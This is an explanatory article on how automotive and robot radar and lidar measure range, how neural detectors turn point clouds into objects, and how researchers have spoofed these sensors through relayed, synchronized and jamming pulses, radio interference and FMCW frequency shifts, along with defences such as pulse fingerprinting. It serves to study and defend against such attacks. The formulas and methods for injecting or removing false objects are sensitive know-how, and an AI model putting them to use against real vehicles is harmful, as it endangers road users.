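# Radar and lidar spoofing and the failures of learned perception in cars and robots

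## How do radar and lidar measure, and how does a network interpret the result?

Radar and lidar sensors measure distance by sending out a signal and timing its reflection. In a modern car or robot, a neural network turns these measurements into a list of nearby objects. The sensor's measurement or the network's output can be wrong, and either failure can occur without the other.

Radar uses radio waves, and lidar uses laser light, usually infrared. Cars use both to keep their distance and avoid collisions, and some robots and drones use smaller versions to navigate. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines embodied AI as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device in the real world. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and inspection drones all fit this definition. In such machines, a corrupted observation can lead to physical harm, according to *Security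 of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026).

A return is any signal that the sensor accepts as a reflection of what it sent out. A false return comes from an outside signal, with no reflecting object at the reported place. Spoofing means sending signals to a sensor so that it reports plausible but false measurements. It can take the form of injection, which adds points or objects that do not exist, or removal, which makes a real object's points disappear.

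### Lidar: timing a pulse

The most common automotive lidar fires a laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds and waits for the light to come back. Light travels at a known speed c, about 300 million metres per second, so the delay t gives the distance:

range = c × t / 2

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying the echo's delay by the speed of light and dividing by two, because the light travels out and back. Each nanosecond of delay therefore adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance. A car 30 metres away returns its echo after 200 nanoseconds. If the pulse that the lidar treats as the echo arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the lidar places the car at 45 metres, 15 metres too far. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the false assumption that this pulse is the reflection of the one the lidar sent.

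A lidar's light detector turns incoming light into a voltage, which also fluctuates with sunlight. In the design that Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes as the industry's mainstream, a circuit detects echoes crudely, by comparing the voltage with a threshold and recording the moment it rises above it. Raising the threshold blocks more noise but misses more faint echoes from distant or dark objects. Guo sets it at five times the standard deviation of the noise, so that background light alone crosses it fewer than three times in ten million comparisons. A receiver that stays open for 4 microseconds, long enough for an echo from 600 metres, makes 400 comparisons per pulse. Guo calculates that even when an echo is so faint that the lidar catches it only half the time, 99.977 percent of the ranges it reports come from the echo rather than from noise.

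That is very good reliability against sunlight, but the calculation assumes random Gaussian noise, and a deliberate pulse does not behave that way. If the pulse arrives while the receiver is open and is bright enough to cross the threshold, the receiver counts it as an echo.

One pulse gives one distance, so the lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to cover a scene. The Velodyne VLP-16, which Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, stacks 16 lasers over a vertical angle of 30 degrees and spins them through a full circle. Each accepted echo becomes a point, with its direction taken from where the laser was aiming and its distance from the delay. The points from one scan form the point cloud.

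Some lidars sweep the frequency of a continuous laser beam instead of firing pulses. Guo notes that neither background light nor incoherent light from other devices affects their ranging, because the receiver compares the incoming wave with the lidar's own. Pulsed lidars, still the most popular type, are susceptible to both.

### Radar: comparing frequencies

Frequency sweeping is the normal method in automotive radar. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar, or FMCW radar, emits a wave whose frequency climbs steadily, and engineers call one such sweep a chirp. While the echo is on its way, the outgoing wave keeps climbing. The echo therefore comes back at a lower frequency than the one the radar is emitting by then, and the gap grows with the distance. The radar mixes the two waves and reads off the difference, the beat frequency. For a sweep that rises at slope S, a delay of t produces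 a beat frequency of S × t, and putting this into the lidar formula gives:

range = c × beat frequency / (2 × S)

If the slope is 30 megahertz per microsecond, a beat frequency of 2 megahertz means a delay of one fifteenth of a microsecond and a distance of 10 metres. An FMCW radar therefore also measures time, but indirectly, and anything that shifts the beat frequency shifts the reported distance. Several objects produce several beat frequencies at once, which a Fourier transform separates. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), a thesis on steering small drones by radar, states that two objects must be at least c / (2 × B) apart to be distinguished, where c is the speed of light and B is the band of frequencies the sweep covers. For a sweep of 1 gigahertz, that is 15 centimetres.

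The radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of successive chirps. A car approaching at 10 metres per second comes half a millimetre closer in 50 microseconds, which is far too little for the radar to detect as a change in distance. But this shortens the round trip by one millimetre, and the wavelength at 77 gigahertz is only 3.9 millimetres, so the phase of the echo shifts by about a quarter of a cycle. The radar computes the speed as wavelength × Δφ / (4π × T), where Δφ is the phase shift and T is the time between chirps. This Doppler measurement covers only motion towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian walking straight across its line of sight has almost no Doppler speed.

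A radar needs several antennas to measure angle. A wave arriving from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the next, and the phase difference between them gives the direction. More antennas give a finer angle, and designers can multiply the effective number by using several transmitters, so that three transmitters and four receivers work like twelve antennas. Small, cheap radars still measure distance and speed much more precisely than direction.

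At this stage the radar holds a map of signal strength for every combination of distance and speed, most of it noise. A fixed threshold would do badly here, since the noise varies across the map. The usual solution is CFAR, short for constant false alarm rate, which adjusts the threshold from place to place. In the version that the thesis explains, the processor takes one cell of the map, skips its immediate neighbours, averages the power in the N cells around them, and multiplies the average by a factor α:

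α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

P is the false-alarm rate the designer will accept. With 16 surrounding cells and one false alarm in 10,000, α is about 12, so an echo must be about 12 times as strong as its surroundings to count as a target. An echo that counts as a target in a quiet part of the map can therefore be missed in a noisy part. An outside signal can do harm by passing for a target or by raising the noise around a real one.

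Radar can produce false, missing or unstable returns without any attacker. In *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list clutter, interference and echoes that bounce off several surfaces among the causes. They also point out that CFAR discards everything below the threshold before a network processes the data, and no later stage can recover it. Most networks still start from the point cloud, but some newer ones avoid this loss. *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes one that reads the radar's full spectrum from before the threshold.

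### From points to objects

A point cloud contains only positions, with intensity or speed attached. A lidar scan of a car parked 20 metres ahead, for example, includes points on the car's surface but doesn't identify them as a car. A neural network called the detector turns the point cloud into a list of objects, such as cars and pedestrians. Cao and colleagues give an unusually complete account of the detector used in 2019 by Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system.

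The scan arrives as a list of points with four numbers each, three coordinates and an intensity. Apollo compares them with a detailed map and drops those that lie off the road. It lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the surroundings, out to 60 metres by default, and sorts the remaining points into the cells by their horizontal position. For each cell it then computes eight features:

- the greatest height and the mean height of the points;
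- the intensity of the highest point and the mean intensity;
- the number of points, and whether there are any at all;
- the direction and the distance of the cell itself.

The network receives only these features. The last two are the same in every scan, so only the other six depend on what the lidar measured in a cell. Quite different arrangements of points can give the same six values.

The network returns several values for every cell. The most important, objectness, is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle. Others give the offset to the centre of that obstacle, its height, the confidence in the detection (which Apollo calls positiveness) and the probability of each class, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Apollo keeps the cells with an objectness above 0.5, links them into clusters, and drops any cluster whose average positiveness is 0.1 or lower. The parked car should remain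 as one cluster. Apollo then uses the points in those cells to build a box with a length, width and height, and a tracker matches the box to those from earlier scans and adds speed, acceleration and turning rate. The planning software needs this result before it can brake for the obstacle or steer around it.

The system can discard a few stray points at several stages. They may lie off the road, or raise a cell's objectness score only to 0.49. But the same thresholds also make the system's output change abruptly. A slight change in the features that raises the score from 0.49 to 0.51 can add the cell to an obstacle, and with enough such cells the system detects an obstacle that isn't there.

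Apollo's pipeline of 2019 is a historical example. *SoK*, a computer security survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), names PointPillars and PointRCNN as examples of lidar detectors. PointPillars divides the scene into vertical columns and learns which features to compute in each, while PointRCNN works on the points directly. Unlike Apollo's pipeline, neither depends on eight features that an engineer picked. Radar detectors have also adopted columns and grids, according to Wu and colleagues, and the most active line of research is now sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the scene.

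Li and colleagues see the industry moving from separate modules towards end-to-end models, where perception and planning are no longer separate steps. Such models are harder to interpret, so a wrong conclusion is harder to find. Research on attacks has not caught up. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, but they classed end-to-end driving among the "unusual" architectures and left it out. Their survey and most of the experiments describe a machine that produces a list of objects as an intermediate step.

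### Adversarial examples

A detector can err by accident, on a scene unlike its training data, or because somebody gave it an adversarial example, which is an input chosen to make a network give a wrong output. In image recognition, an adversarial example often differs from the original image too little for people to notice. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and the breakthrough to 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to search for such inputs. They used the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input, to find changes that move the output towards a wrong answer.

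Cao and colleagues give the standard formulation. For a network M, an ordinary input x and a wrong answer y′ that the attacker wants, find the x′ that

- differs as little as possible from x,
- makes the network answer M(x′) = y′, and
- belongs to the set of valid inputs.

The last condition matters far more for a lidar than for an image file. Anyone who can edit an image file can set each pixel to any value, but a lidar's point cloud must be one that the lidar could have produced, with each point along a direction in which it fired. An attacker who works through the sensor has even less freedom, because each false point requires a signal that the sensor accepts. An attacker can also change the object instead of interfering with the sensor. NIST cites printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a network misread a road sign.

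Attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the network's inner workings, while a black-box attack assumes none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST regards white-box attacks mainly as worst-case tests and black-box attacks as more practical. An adversarial example built with full knowledge of one network sometimes works on another whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know.

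### Scene, measurement, conclusion

The sensor turns a scene s into a measurement z = h(s), and the detector turns that measurement into a conclusion y = f(z). In *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on sensors of all kinds, Yan, Shin and colleagues break h into a series of components. Each component takes the previous one's output plus some noise, and an attack is extra noise that somebody has chosen. They call a measurement trustworthy if it reflects reality, and they leave out attacks that alter the thing measured. For example, pointing a hairdryer at a thermometer raises the reading, but the reading is still correct for the air around the thermometer. By the same reasoning, an oddly shaped object on the road is not an attack on the lidar, because the lidar measures the object as it is.

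An error in the measurement z does not always cause an error in the network's conclusion y. Cao and colleagues injected false walls and other shapes into a lidar's data without tailoring them to the network, and Apollo reported none of them as obstacles. An attack on the sensor also causes the network to fail when the false measurement leads to a matching false conclusion. This can happen in two ways, and a third kind of failure requires no false measurement.

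In a *convincing fake*, z is false but looks like a real object. The point cloud contains what a car at that distance would produce, so the network reports a car. An attack that removes an object can likewise produce a point cloud that looks like an empty road. In both cases, y is wrong about the scene even though the network interpreted the data correctly. Such an attack should therefore work on practically any competent detector, and a better network that reads the same data would not help. It remains an open question whether anyone can make the sensor report such a complete fake.

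An *unconvincing fake* is a false z that does not resemble a real object but still causes the network to err, so both the sensor and the network have failed. The false points act as an adversarial example delivered through the sensor. Whether the attack works depends on the network, so success against one detector is weak evidence that it will work against another. It may also depend on the sensor. Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained on one radar may learn the quirks of that radar's processing instead of features common to radars in general. There is no reason to expect an attack that exploits those quirks to work on other radars.

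The border between the two kinds of fake is not sharp, because whether a fake looks like a real object depends on how it is judged. One test is whether its width fits its distance. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 20 degrees of the view at 5 metres and about 5 degrees at 20 metres, so a dense cluster 5 degrees wide could pass for a car at 20 metres but should not at 5 metres.

In a *misread truth*, z is correct to within the sensor's ordinary accuracy, but the network misinterprets it. There is therefore no sensor error that could carry over. However, an older finding from image recognition, that a suitably chosen object can make a network fail, may carry over to networks that read lidar or radar. Protecting the signal does not prevent this kind of failure.

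Perception software can also misread accurate sensor data when no attacker is present. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 5.2 seconds before, at roughly 100 metres, and the system reported no sensor failure on that trip. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. The design was at fault as well as the classification, because the developers had chosen the rule that discarded her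 track and had made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

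## How are false returns put into a lidar?

A pulsed lidar accepts any bright enough light of a suitable wavelength that arrives while its receiver is open, because the timing does not identify the light's source. The receiver of the Velodyne VLP-16 stays open for 667 nanoseconds after each pulse. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) attributes the weakness to the shared physical channel, because the outside light and the true echo reach the same detector in the same form. The outside light is often stronger because it comes straight from its source, while an echo is only the small part of a pulse that a surface scattered back.

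Outside light can change the timing of a return but not its direction, which the lidar takes from its own aim when it fired. If u is a vector of length 1 along the beam and r is the true distance, a false return puts the point at

position = (r + Δr) × u, where Δr = c × Δt / 2

and Δt is the difference in arrival time. The point slides in or out along the beam and cannot move sideways. To draw a shape, an attacker has to choose which beams to affect and a distance for each.

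An attacker can put false points only on beams that the lidar fires while its receiver is taking in light from the attacker's direction. In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) calculated that the VLP-16's receiver needs to accept light over an angle of only 0.0048 degrees, but their results suggested that it accepted light over about 2 degrees. When they shone a strong light at a slant onto the curved glass cover, false points also appeared on the lidar's beams in directions where there was no light source, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light.

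### Relayed and synchronized signals

The simplest way to produce a plausible echo is to send the lidar's own pulse back late. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues did this to an ibeo LUX 3 facing a wall one metre away. The lidar reported further echoes at 20 and 50 metres. This model records up to three echoes per pulse, so the real wall stayed in place and the false ones appeared behind it. In a related test, the lidar's tracking software labelled false walls "unknown big" and sometimes "car", but it registered one of them as three new objects in less than half a second.

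A relay can answer only after the pulse has reached it, which limits where the false point can go:

false distance = distance of the source + c × d / 2

The added delay d cannot be negative, so the false object always lies behind the attacker's device and in the same direction. Delays in the cables and circuits kept Petit and colleagues from placing a false object nearer than 20 metres. Shin and colleagues concluded that the attacker, being closer than the false object, would be the most threatening object on the road.

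Shin and colleagues got around the limit by exploiting the lidar's regular firing schedule. A lidar matches each echo to the last pulse it fired. Because the VLP-16 fires at fixed times, light sent in response to one pulse can be timed to arrive just after a later pulse, and the lidar registers it as a quick echo of that later pulse. With their light source 12 metres away, they produced false points between the source and the lidar. This technique, called synchronized spoofing, works only if the attacker can predict when the lidar will fire. They produced at most ten points at once. Spread over 2 degrees, ten points would span the width of a car 55 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance from 60 miles per hour.

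### Unsynchronized interference

An attacker who only wants to ruin the point cloud does not need to predict anything. Shin and colleagues also shone a steady light at the VLP-16. A weak light produced many randomly placed points, perhaps because it raised the background level close enough to the detection threshold for ordinary noise to cross it. A strong light left a whole sector blank, and a metal plate about 40 centimetres across disappeared from the point cloud.

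That effect was small and brief. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes high-frequency removal, which replaces the steady light with pulses that come faster than the lidar fires, so that at least one falls into every measurement. Because the pulses are not synchronized with the scan, each real point jumps to a random distance along its beam or drops out of the lidar's reported range. In one indoor test, a person and most of the wall vanished, leaving scattered stray points.

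The damage from jamming is hard to undo. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the resulting point cloud is close to random noise and has no structure that software could use to rebuild the scene. However, jamming is easier to notice than synchronized spoofing. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that jamming usually causes an abrupt change in point density, and that the effect ends when the interference stops. Synchronized spoofing requires precise aim and timing for as long as the attacker wants the illusion to last.

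### From ten points to six thousand

Most research after 2017 used the same lidar, the VLP-16, and the number of points that researchers could inject grew quickly. Cao and colleagues reached 60 in 2019. That is far too few to reproduce the shape of a car, so they arranged the points to exploit a network whose inner workings they knew. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* raised the number to 200 and produced false objects without knowing how the target network worked.

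In 2023, attacks could manipulate thousands of points. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes one 2023 system, PLA-LiDAR, which could hide objects as well as create them. Sato and colleagues describe another, which removed objects by synchronized spoofing. Most lidars discard readings below a minimum distance, because very short flight times are hard to measure. The attack made about 4,000 real points appear closer than that minimum, so the lidar discarded them, which was enough to remove a pedestrian from its output.

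In work presented in February 2024, Sato and colleagues improved the spoofing device's optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. That was enough to fake a whole car, since a car just ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. The team drew text, a car and a person in the point cloud. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next.

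An attacker could therefore inject enough points into this one lidar to make a convincing fake, at least at the sensor level. The attackers of 2019 and 2020 could inject too few points to do this, so they had to rely on weaknesses in the network. Sato and colleagues tested only a stationary lidar, between 2 and 10 metres from the source. Daylight did not reduce the number of points they could inject at 10 metres, which was 6,514 outdoors and 6,131 indoors. An earlier group had found far fewer outdoors, which Sato and colleagues attribute to a poorly focused beam.

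### Nine lidars compared

Nobody had checked whether results from the VLP-16, a 2016 model, held for other lidars. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three first-generation and six newer models. They measured seven systematically and examined the Velodyne VLS-128 and the Leddar Pixell as special cases. They recognised false points mainly by their brightness, because direct laser light is much brighter at the receiver than light reflected from a wall.

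The injected points for the two older models in the table come from synchronized spoofing. The team could not synchronize with the other five, so it fired rapid pulses and counted the points that appeared. All the removal figures come from unsynchronized pulses. Percentages are the share of points affected within the sector that the attack reached.

| Lidar | Protective feature | Points injected | Points removed |
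|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 (98.5%) | 5,358 (78.1%) |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | none | 9,711 (82.9%) | 8,778 (72.2%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomization | 28 (43.8%) | 28 (43.8%) |
| Robosense Helios | timing randomization | 3,203 (19.4%) | 4,108 (24.8%) |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomization | 19,182 (79.9%) | about 19,200 (79.9%) |
| Intel L515 | timing randomization | 321 (0.1%) | about 206,000 (91.3%) |
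| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 (2.1%) | 113 (2.1%) |

The number of false points is not a reliable measure of how much control the attacker had or how well the sensor was protected. The Horizon reported more than 19,000 false points, but they formed a random cloud rather than a chosen shape. The OS1-32 reported only 28, but the team could not buy a strong enough laser at its unusual wavelength, so the test is weak evidence of how well its timing randomization works. The Helios looks more resistant than it is because its field of view is unusually tall and the beam reached only the middle, where cars and pedestrians appear.

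The team could inject a pattern of its choice only on the VLP-16, which fires one laser at a time in a fixed order, so each false point can have its own distance. The VLP-32c is just as predictable but fires two lasers at once, so a single outside pulse always creates two false points at the same distance. False points move together in groups of eight on the VLS-128 and in whole columns of 32 on the OS1-32. In a press release carried by Newswise (2024), Sato said that chosen patterns work "only on first-generation LiDAR systems". The paper supports a narrower claim, that they can work on one first-generation model but not on another.

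More recent attacks still require a known scan pattern. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects false shapes to mislead a robot about its own position, makes this assumption and acknowledges that the attack may have little effect on newer lidars.

### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

Manufacturers introduced both features to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers. Timing randomization varies when each pulse leaves. The lidar records that time, so its true measurements stay correct, but an attacker who has to predict it will be wrong by a different amount for each pulse. Sato and colleagues measured the firing intervals and calculated that the distances of the false points would have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres for the Helios, 7.5 for the L515, 33 for the OS1-32 and 110 for the Pixell. Even 1.5 metres is enough to spread the flat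 rear of a fake car over several metres, although some detectors still report a car.

Removal is much less sensitive to timing, because the real points can go anywhere as long as they leave the object. Unsynchronized pulses reach the receiver whenever it opens, so they also removed points from lidars with randomized timing.

A relay also does not need to predict when the lidar will fire, because it responds to each pulse as it arrives. A relayed signal moved an entire row of measurements far into the distance on the Pixell, a flash lidar that lights a broad area at once instead of scanning it with a narrow beam. Relaying is the oldest of these methods and is weak at creating false objects, but this result suggests that it could remove real ones.

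Pulse fingerprinting tests the light itself. The XT32 emits pulses in pairs, and Sato and colleagues infer that it varies the gap between the two and accepts only echoes with the right gap. Hesai has not published the details. Blind pulses sometimes matched by chance, which accounts for the 113 points in the table. The obvious remedy is a longer code with more pulses, but safety rules cap the laser power that may reach a person's eye in a given time. A lidar that divides its power among N pulses gives each of them 1/N, and its range shrinks to roughly

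range with N pulses = range with one pulse / √N

Using four pulses per measurement would cut a 200-metre range to 100 metres. One way to avoid this loss is to use a wavelength that the eye tolerates better, such as 1550 nanometres. Randomizing the timing reduces neither range nor eye safety.

The short code turned out to be too weak. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, published in 2025, describes an adapted removal attack that worked against fingerprinting and on moving cars. A Japanese team responded with a second mark that needs no additional pulses. The prototype by Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, varies both the gap Δt between two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts a pair only if

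|measured gap − Δt| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same fraction of their light, so a true echo preserves the ratio.

With a pedestrian 40 metres away and unsynchronized pulses hitting the receiver, the lidar measured 73 percent of the points correctly with the second mark and none without it. The result is promising, but the test was limited. The team worked indoors and applied the strength check afterwards, to recordings of two scans made at different laser strengths. The chip has not yet done this live, within a single measurement.

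No fingerprint of this kind stops a relay, because the relay sends back the lidar's own pulse with its fingerprint intact. Shin and colleagues recognized in 2017 that randomized pulses can keep an attacker from placing false points nearer to the lidar than the attacking device, but not farther away. Nonaka and colleagues also leave relays to other defences.

### Interference with the electronics

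All these protections examine light, and an attacker can also bypass the light. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, aimed radio-frequency interference at five commercial lidars. The wires and circuit traces inside a lidar act as unintended antennas, so the interference enters behind the optics. The team produced four effects:

- small range errors, of up to 10 centimetres, when the interference distorted the electrical signal of a real echo;
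- removal of some or all points;
- injection of points, when the interference imitated the electrical signal of an echo;
- a complete shutdown.

Some of the removals came from the lidar's self-monitoring rather than its distance measurement. A lidar monitors its own temperature and voltages and may reject its data when those readings look wrong. Under interference, the VLP-16's reported temperature swung between −200 and 150 degrees Celsius, while the true value was about 40. Jin and colleagues distinguished fault alarms from drowned-out echoes by slowly weakening the interference. In some cases the points came back gradually, as they would if the interference had been drowning out the echoes. In others they all came back at once, which fits a fault alarm that had cleared. The shutdowns also came from self-monitoring. The VLP-16's recorded rotation speed fell from 600 to 19 turns per minute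 before it switched off, probably because the interference corrupted the sensor that tracks the motor. It stayed off until somebody restarted it.

Removal worked on all five lidars, but on three it erased only part of the point cloud. Four of the five randomize their timing, and three of those also encode their pulses. Only two older models shut down. The team injected more than 16,000 points into the VLP-16's point cloud, almost all the way around the sensor, because radio waves don't have to enter through the narrow opening that limits a laser. Jin and colleagues put the best laser result at 3,000 points for the same rotation speed, while Sato and colleagues report twice that. Such counts depend on the settings, since a lidar that turns more slowly collects more points per turn.

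Jin and colleagues injected the shape of a pedestrian into the Robosense RS-16, which they list as a lidar with timing randomization. By the reasoning of Sato and colleagues, this should be practically impossible. Weak randomization might explain the result, but the question is open.

The method's main limitation is distance, since removal worked from at most 5.5 metres and the shutdown from half a metre or less. It needs little aiming, however, and in tests with a car moving at under 10 kilometres per hour it hid another car in more than 80 percent of the frames. The small range errors did little harm in a simulation, where five detectors kept more than 92 percent of their usual precision despite errors of up to 10 centimetres.

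*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* deals with yet another entry point, malicious software already inside the lidar that an outside signal merely switches on.

### Lidars without a published test

The experiments cover only lidars that a university can buy. Sato and colleagues could not obtain the lidars Waymo builds for its robotaxis, because Waymo does not sell them, and they did not test 1550-nanometre lidars such as those from Luminar and AEye. Jin and colleagues did not test their method on a commercial autonomous vehicle. No later test of these sensors appears to have been published, so any claim that robotaxis are vulnerable or safe has to be inferred from tests of other lidars.

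The most important gap in the evidence concerns FMCW lidar, which sweeps the frequency of its light. Nonaka and colleagues say it inherently rejects light that does not match its own, but that its cost has kept it out of most cars. This is a good physical reason to expect it to resist the blind pulses that defeat ordinary lidars, but it is not a measurement. It also does not cover an attacker who imitates the sweep or interferes with the electronics behind the receiver.

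## How are false returns put into a radar?

Armed forces were deceiving radars decades before carmakers put them in cars. Noise jamming hides the echo behind a strong signal, much as a strong, steady light overwhelms a lidar. Deception jamming sends the radar plausible false echoes, so that it tracks an aircraft in the wrong place or reports one that does not exist. It usually relies on a repeater, a device that picks up the radar's signal, alters it and sends it back.

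### Range gate pull-off

A radar that follows one aircraft automatically ignores everything outside a short time window around the expected echo. This window, the range gate, typically lasts a few microseconds, which corresponds to several hundred metres. After each pulse the radar re-centres the gate on the signal it found there. Range gate pull-off exploits that rule:

1. A repeater on the aircraft answers each pulse as fast as it can, so that its copy overlaps the true echo.
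2. It then answers a little later each time, and the gate follows the copy if the copy is the stronger signal.
3. The true echo falls outside the gate, and the radar goes on tracking a place where there is no aircraft.

The radar receives both the true return and the false one, but it loses the aircraft because of its rule for choosing between them. An operator watching the whole display could see the two blips separate. Deception jamming therefore exploited the receiver's decision rule, as well as its measurement, long before neural networks interpreted radar data.

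British engineers found this weakness by accident during the Second World War. They expected a new night-fighter radar to ignore the metal foil that bombers dropped to create false echoes, because foil slows quickly in the air and should soon leave the gate. But in tests, the radar locked onto the foil and lost the aircraft.

Engineers later developed leading-edge trackers, which follow only the earliest part of the signal. A repeater needs time to respond, so the true echo arrives first. Jammer designers then covered that part with noise, or predicted the next pulse and placed the copy ahead of the echo. The prediction method was a forerunner of synchronized lidar spoofing. Against radars that select a target by its Doppler speed, a repeater can gradually shift the copy's frequency instead of its delay.

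Drones face the same problem. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a simulated test of radar tracking for drones, includes a "drift" attack in which

false position = true position + α × t × v

where v is a direction, t the time since the attack began and α the speed of the drift. The error starts at zero, so the tracker never has to accept a sudden jump.

### Digital radio frequency memory

Early repeaters stored a signal by circulating it through an analogue loop, which degraded it on every pass. Digital radio frequency memory, which engineers were describing by 1975, records the incoming signal as numbers and plays it back on demand. The jammer can delay the copy, shift its frequency, change its strength, or replay a stored pulse before the next real one arrives.

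The copy also stays coherent with the original, which means it keeps the same phase pattern. A radar receiver compares the incoming signal with the one the radar sent and adds up the energy that matches. According to *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a coherent copy therefore produces a strong false spike. A copy that loses this pattern produces a weaker false target and raises the noise floor, which can trigger alarms in the radar's detection stage and expose the jamming.

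### Distance and speed in an FMCW radar

Car radars reject most outside signals for a similar reason. An FMCW radar mixes each incoming wave with its own sweep and keeps only the low beat frequencies that nearby objects can produce. Graff and Humphreys (2023) point out in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* that the radar is sensitive to only a narrow part of the spectrum at any instant. Another car's radar is therefore unlikely to produce a steady false object by chance. If its sweep rises at a different rate, the beat frequency drifts during the sweep, and the energy spreads over many distances as noise.

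A deliberate copy of the sweep does not have this problem. It can change the reported distance through either its delay or its frequency. If the attacker's device is at distance r, adds a delay d and raises the frequency by F, the radar reports

false range = r + c × d / 2 − c × F / (2 × S)

where S is again the slope of the sweep. In the earlier example, a beat frequency of 2 megahertz meant 10 metres, so a car 30 metres ahead gives 6 megahertz. Suppose a device on that car sends the sweep back 4 megahertz higher than it arrived. The returning wave is now only 2 megahertz below the outgoing one, and the radar reports the car at 10 metres. Lowering the frequency by the same amount would put it at 50.

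A frequency shift can make the false object appear closer than the spoofing device, which a lidar relay's added delay cannot do, and the attacker doesn't need to predict when the radar will transmit.

A spoofer creates a false speed by changing the phase from one false chirp to the next. If the phase advances by a quarter of a cycle each time, the radar in the earlier example reports an approach at about 10 metres per second, even if nothing is moving.

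Graff and Humphreys show that to create a false return, an attacker who doesn't know the radar's settings must estimate the slope, timing and starting frequency of its sweeps, then correct for the motion of both vehicles and for small differences between their clocks. They worked out how to obtain these estimates, but tested the method only in simulation.

### Angle, strength and motion

A convincing false object needs the right direction as well as the right distance and speed. The radar finds direction from the phase differences between its antennas, so a signal from one transmitter makes the false object appear in the transmitter's own direction. An attacker on the roadside can easily create a false car there, but putting it in the victim's lane is much harder.

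The false signal's strength must also fit its apparent distance. A real echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. A car that appears to close in from 35 metres to 5 should therefore return a signal about 2,400 times as strong. An attacker's signal makes only the return trip, so the attacker has to adjust its power to imitate this change. Real echoes also fluctuate, so a radar cannot check signal strength very strictly.

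A false object has to move plausibly. If its distance shrinks by 1 metre every tenth of a second, its Doppler speed must be 10 metres per second. A radar measures distance and speed separately and can compare them, and a tracker can compare each position with the previous ones.

Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, built their attack around this need for consistency. Their target was not car radar but Wi-Fi sensing, which detects people by the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. Earlier attacks changed a single feature, such as the Doppler shift, and left the others inconsistent with it. Kortz and colleagues instead used a panel of switchable radio reflectors to reproduce the whole effect of a recorded event. They distinguish three levels of success:

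- the system draws the conclusion the attacker wants;
- the features it computes also resemble those of the real event;
- the measurement itself matches, to within the sensor's accuracy.

The third level is a convincing fake. In one test where the attacker could not observe the victim's signal directly, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings labeled 58 percent of the fakes as the intended activity, while guessing would have given 20 percent. The attack assumes that nothing else in the room is moving, whereas a road usually has other moving objects.

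### Experiments on car radar

Spoofing a radar requires precise synchronization and accurate estimates, according to the review *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026). Much of the work on spoofing car radar has tried to make do with less precise synchronization and less accurate estimates.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, attacked a 60-gigahertz radar on the roof of a Lincoln test car. They knew the type of radar and therefore its signal. Their equipment was too slow to respond within the same measurement, so it received the radar's signal during one measurement and transmitted a false return several measurements later. They then passed the radar's detections to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. When the radar detected a false obstacle 13 metres ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light, Apollo kept the car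 stationary after the light turned green. Other false obstacles made it brake hard or change lanes. Apollo's decision to brake hard was for a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, but the test car was driving around a car park at about 16.

The team also gained some control over the false object's angle by using two transmitters. They placed one 10 degrees to the left of the radar's axis and the other 10 degrees to the right, and the radar reported a single object between them, at 3 degrees. Raising the power of one transmitter moved the reported object to 7 degrees. At 40 metres, a shift of 6 degrees is about 4 metres sideways, enough to make a car appear to be in the neighbouring lane.

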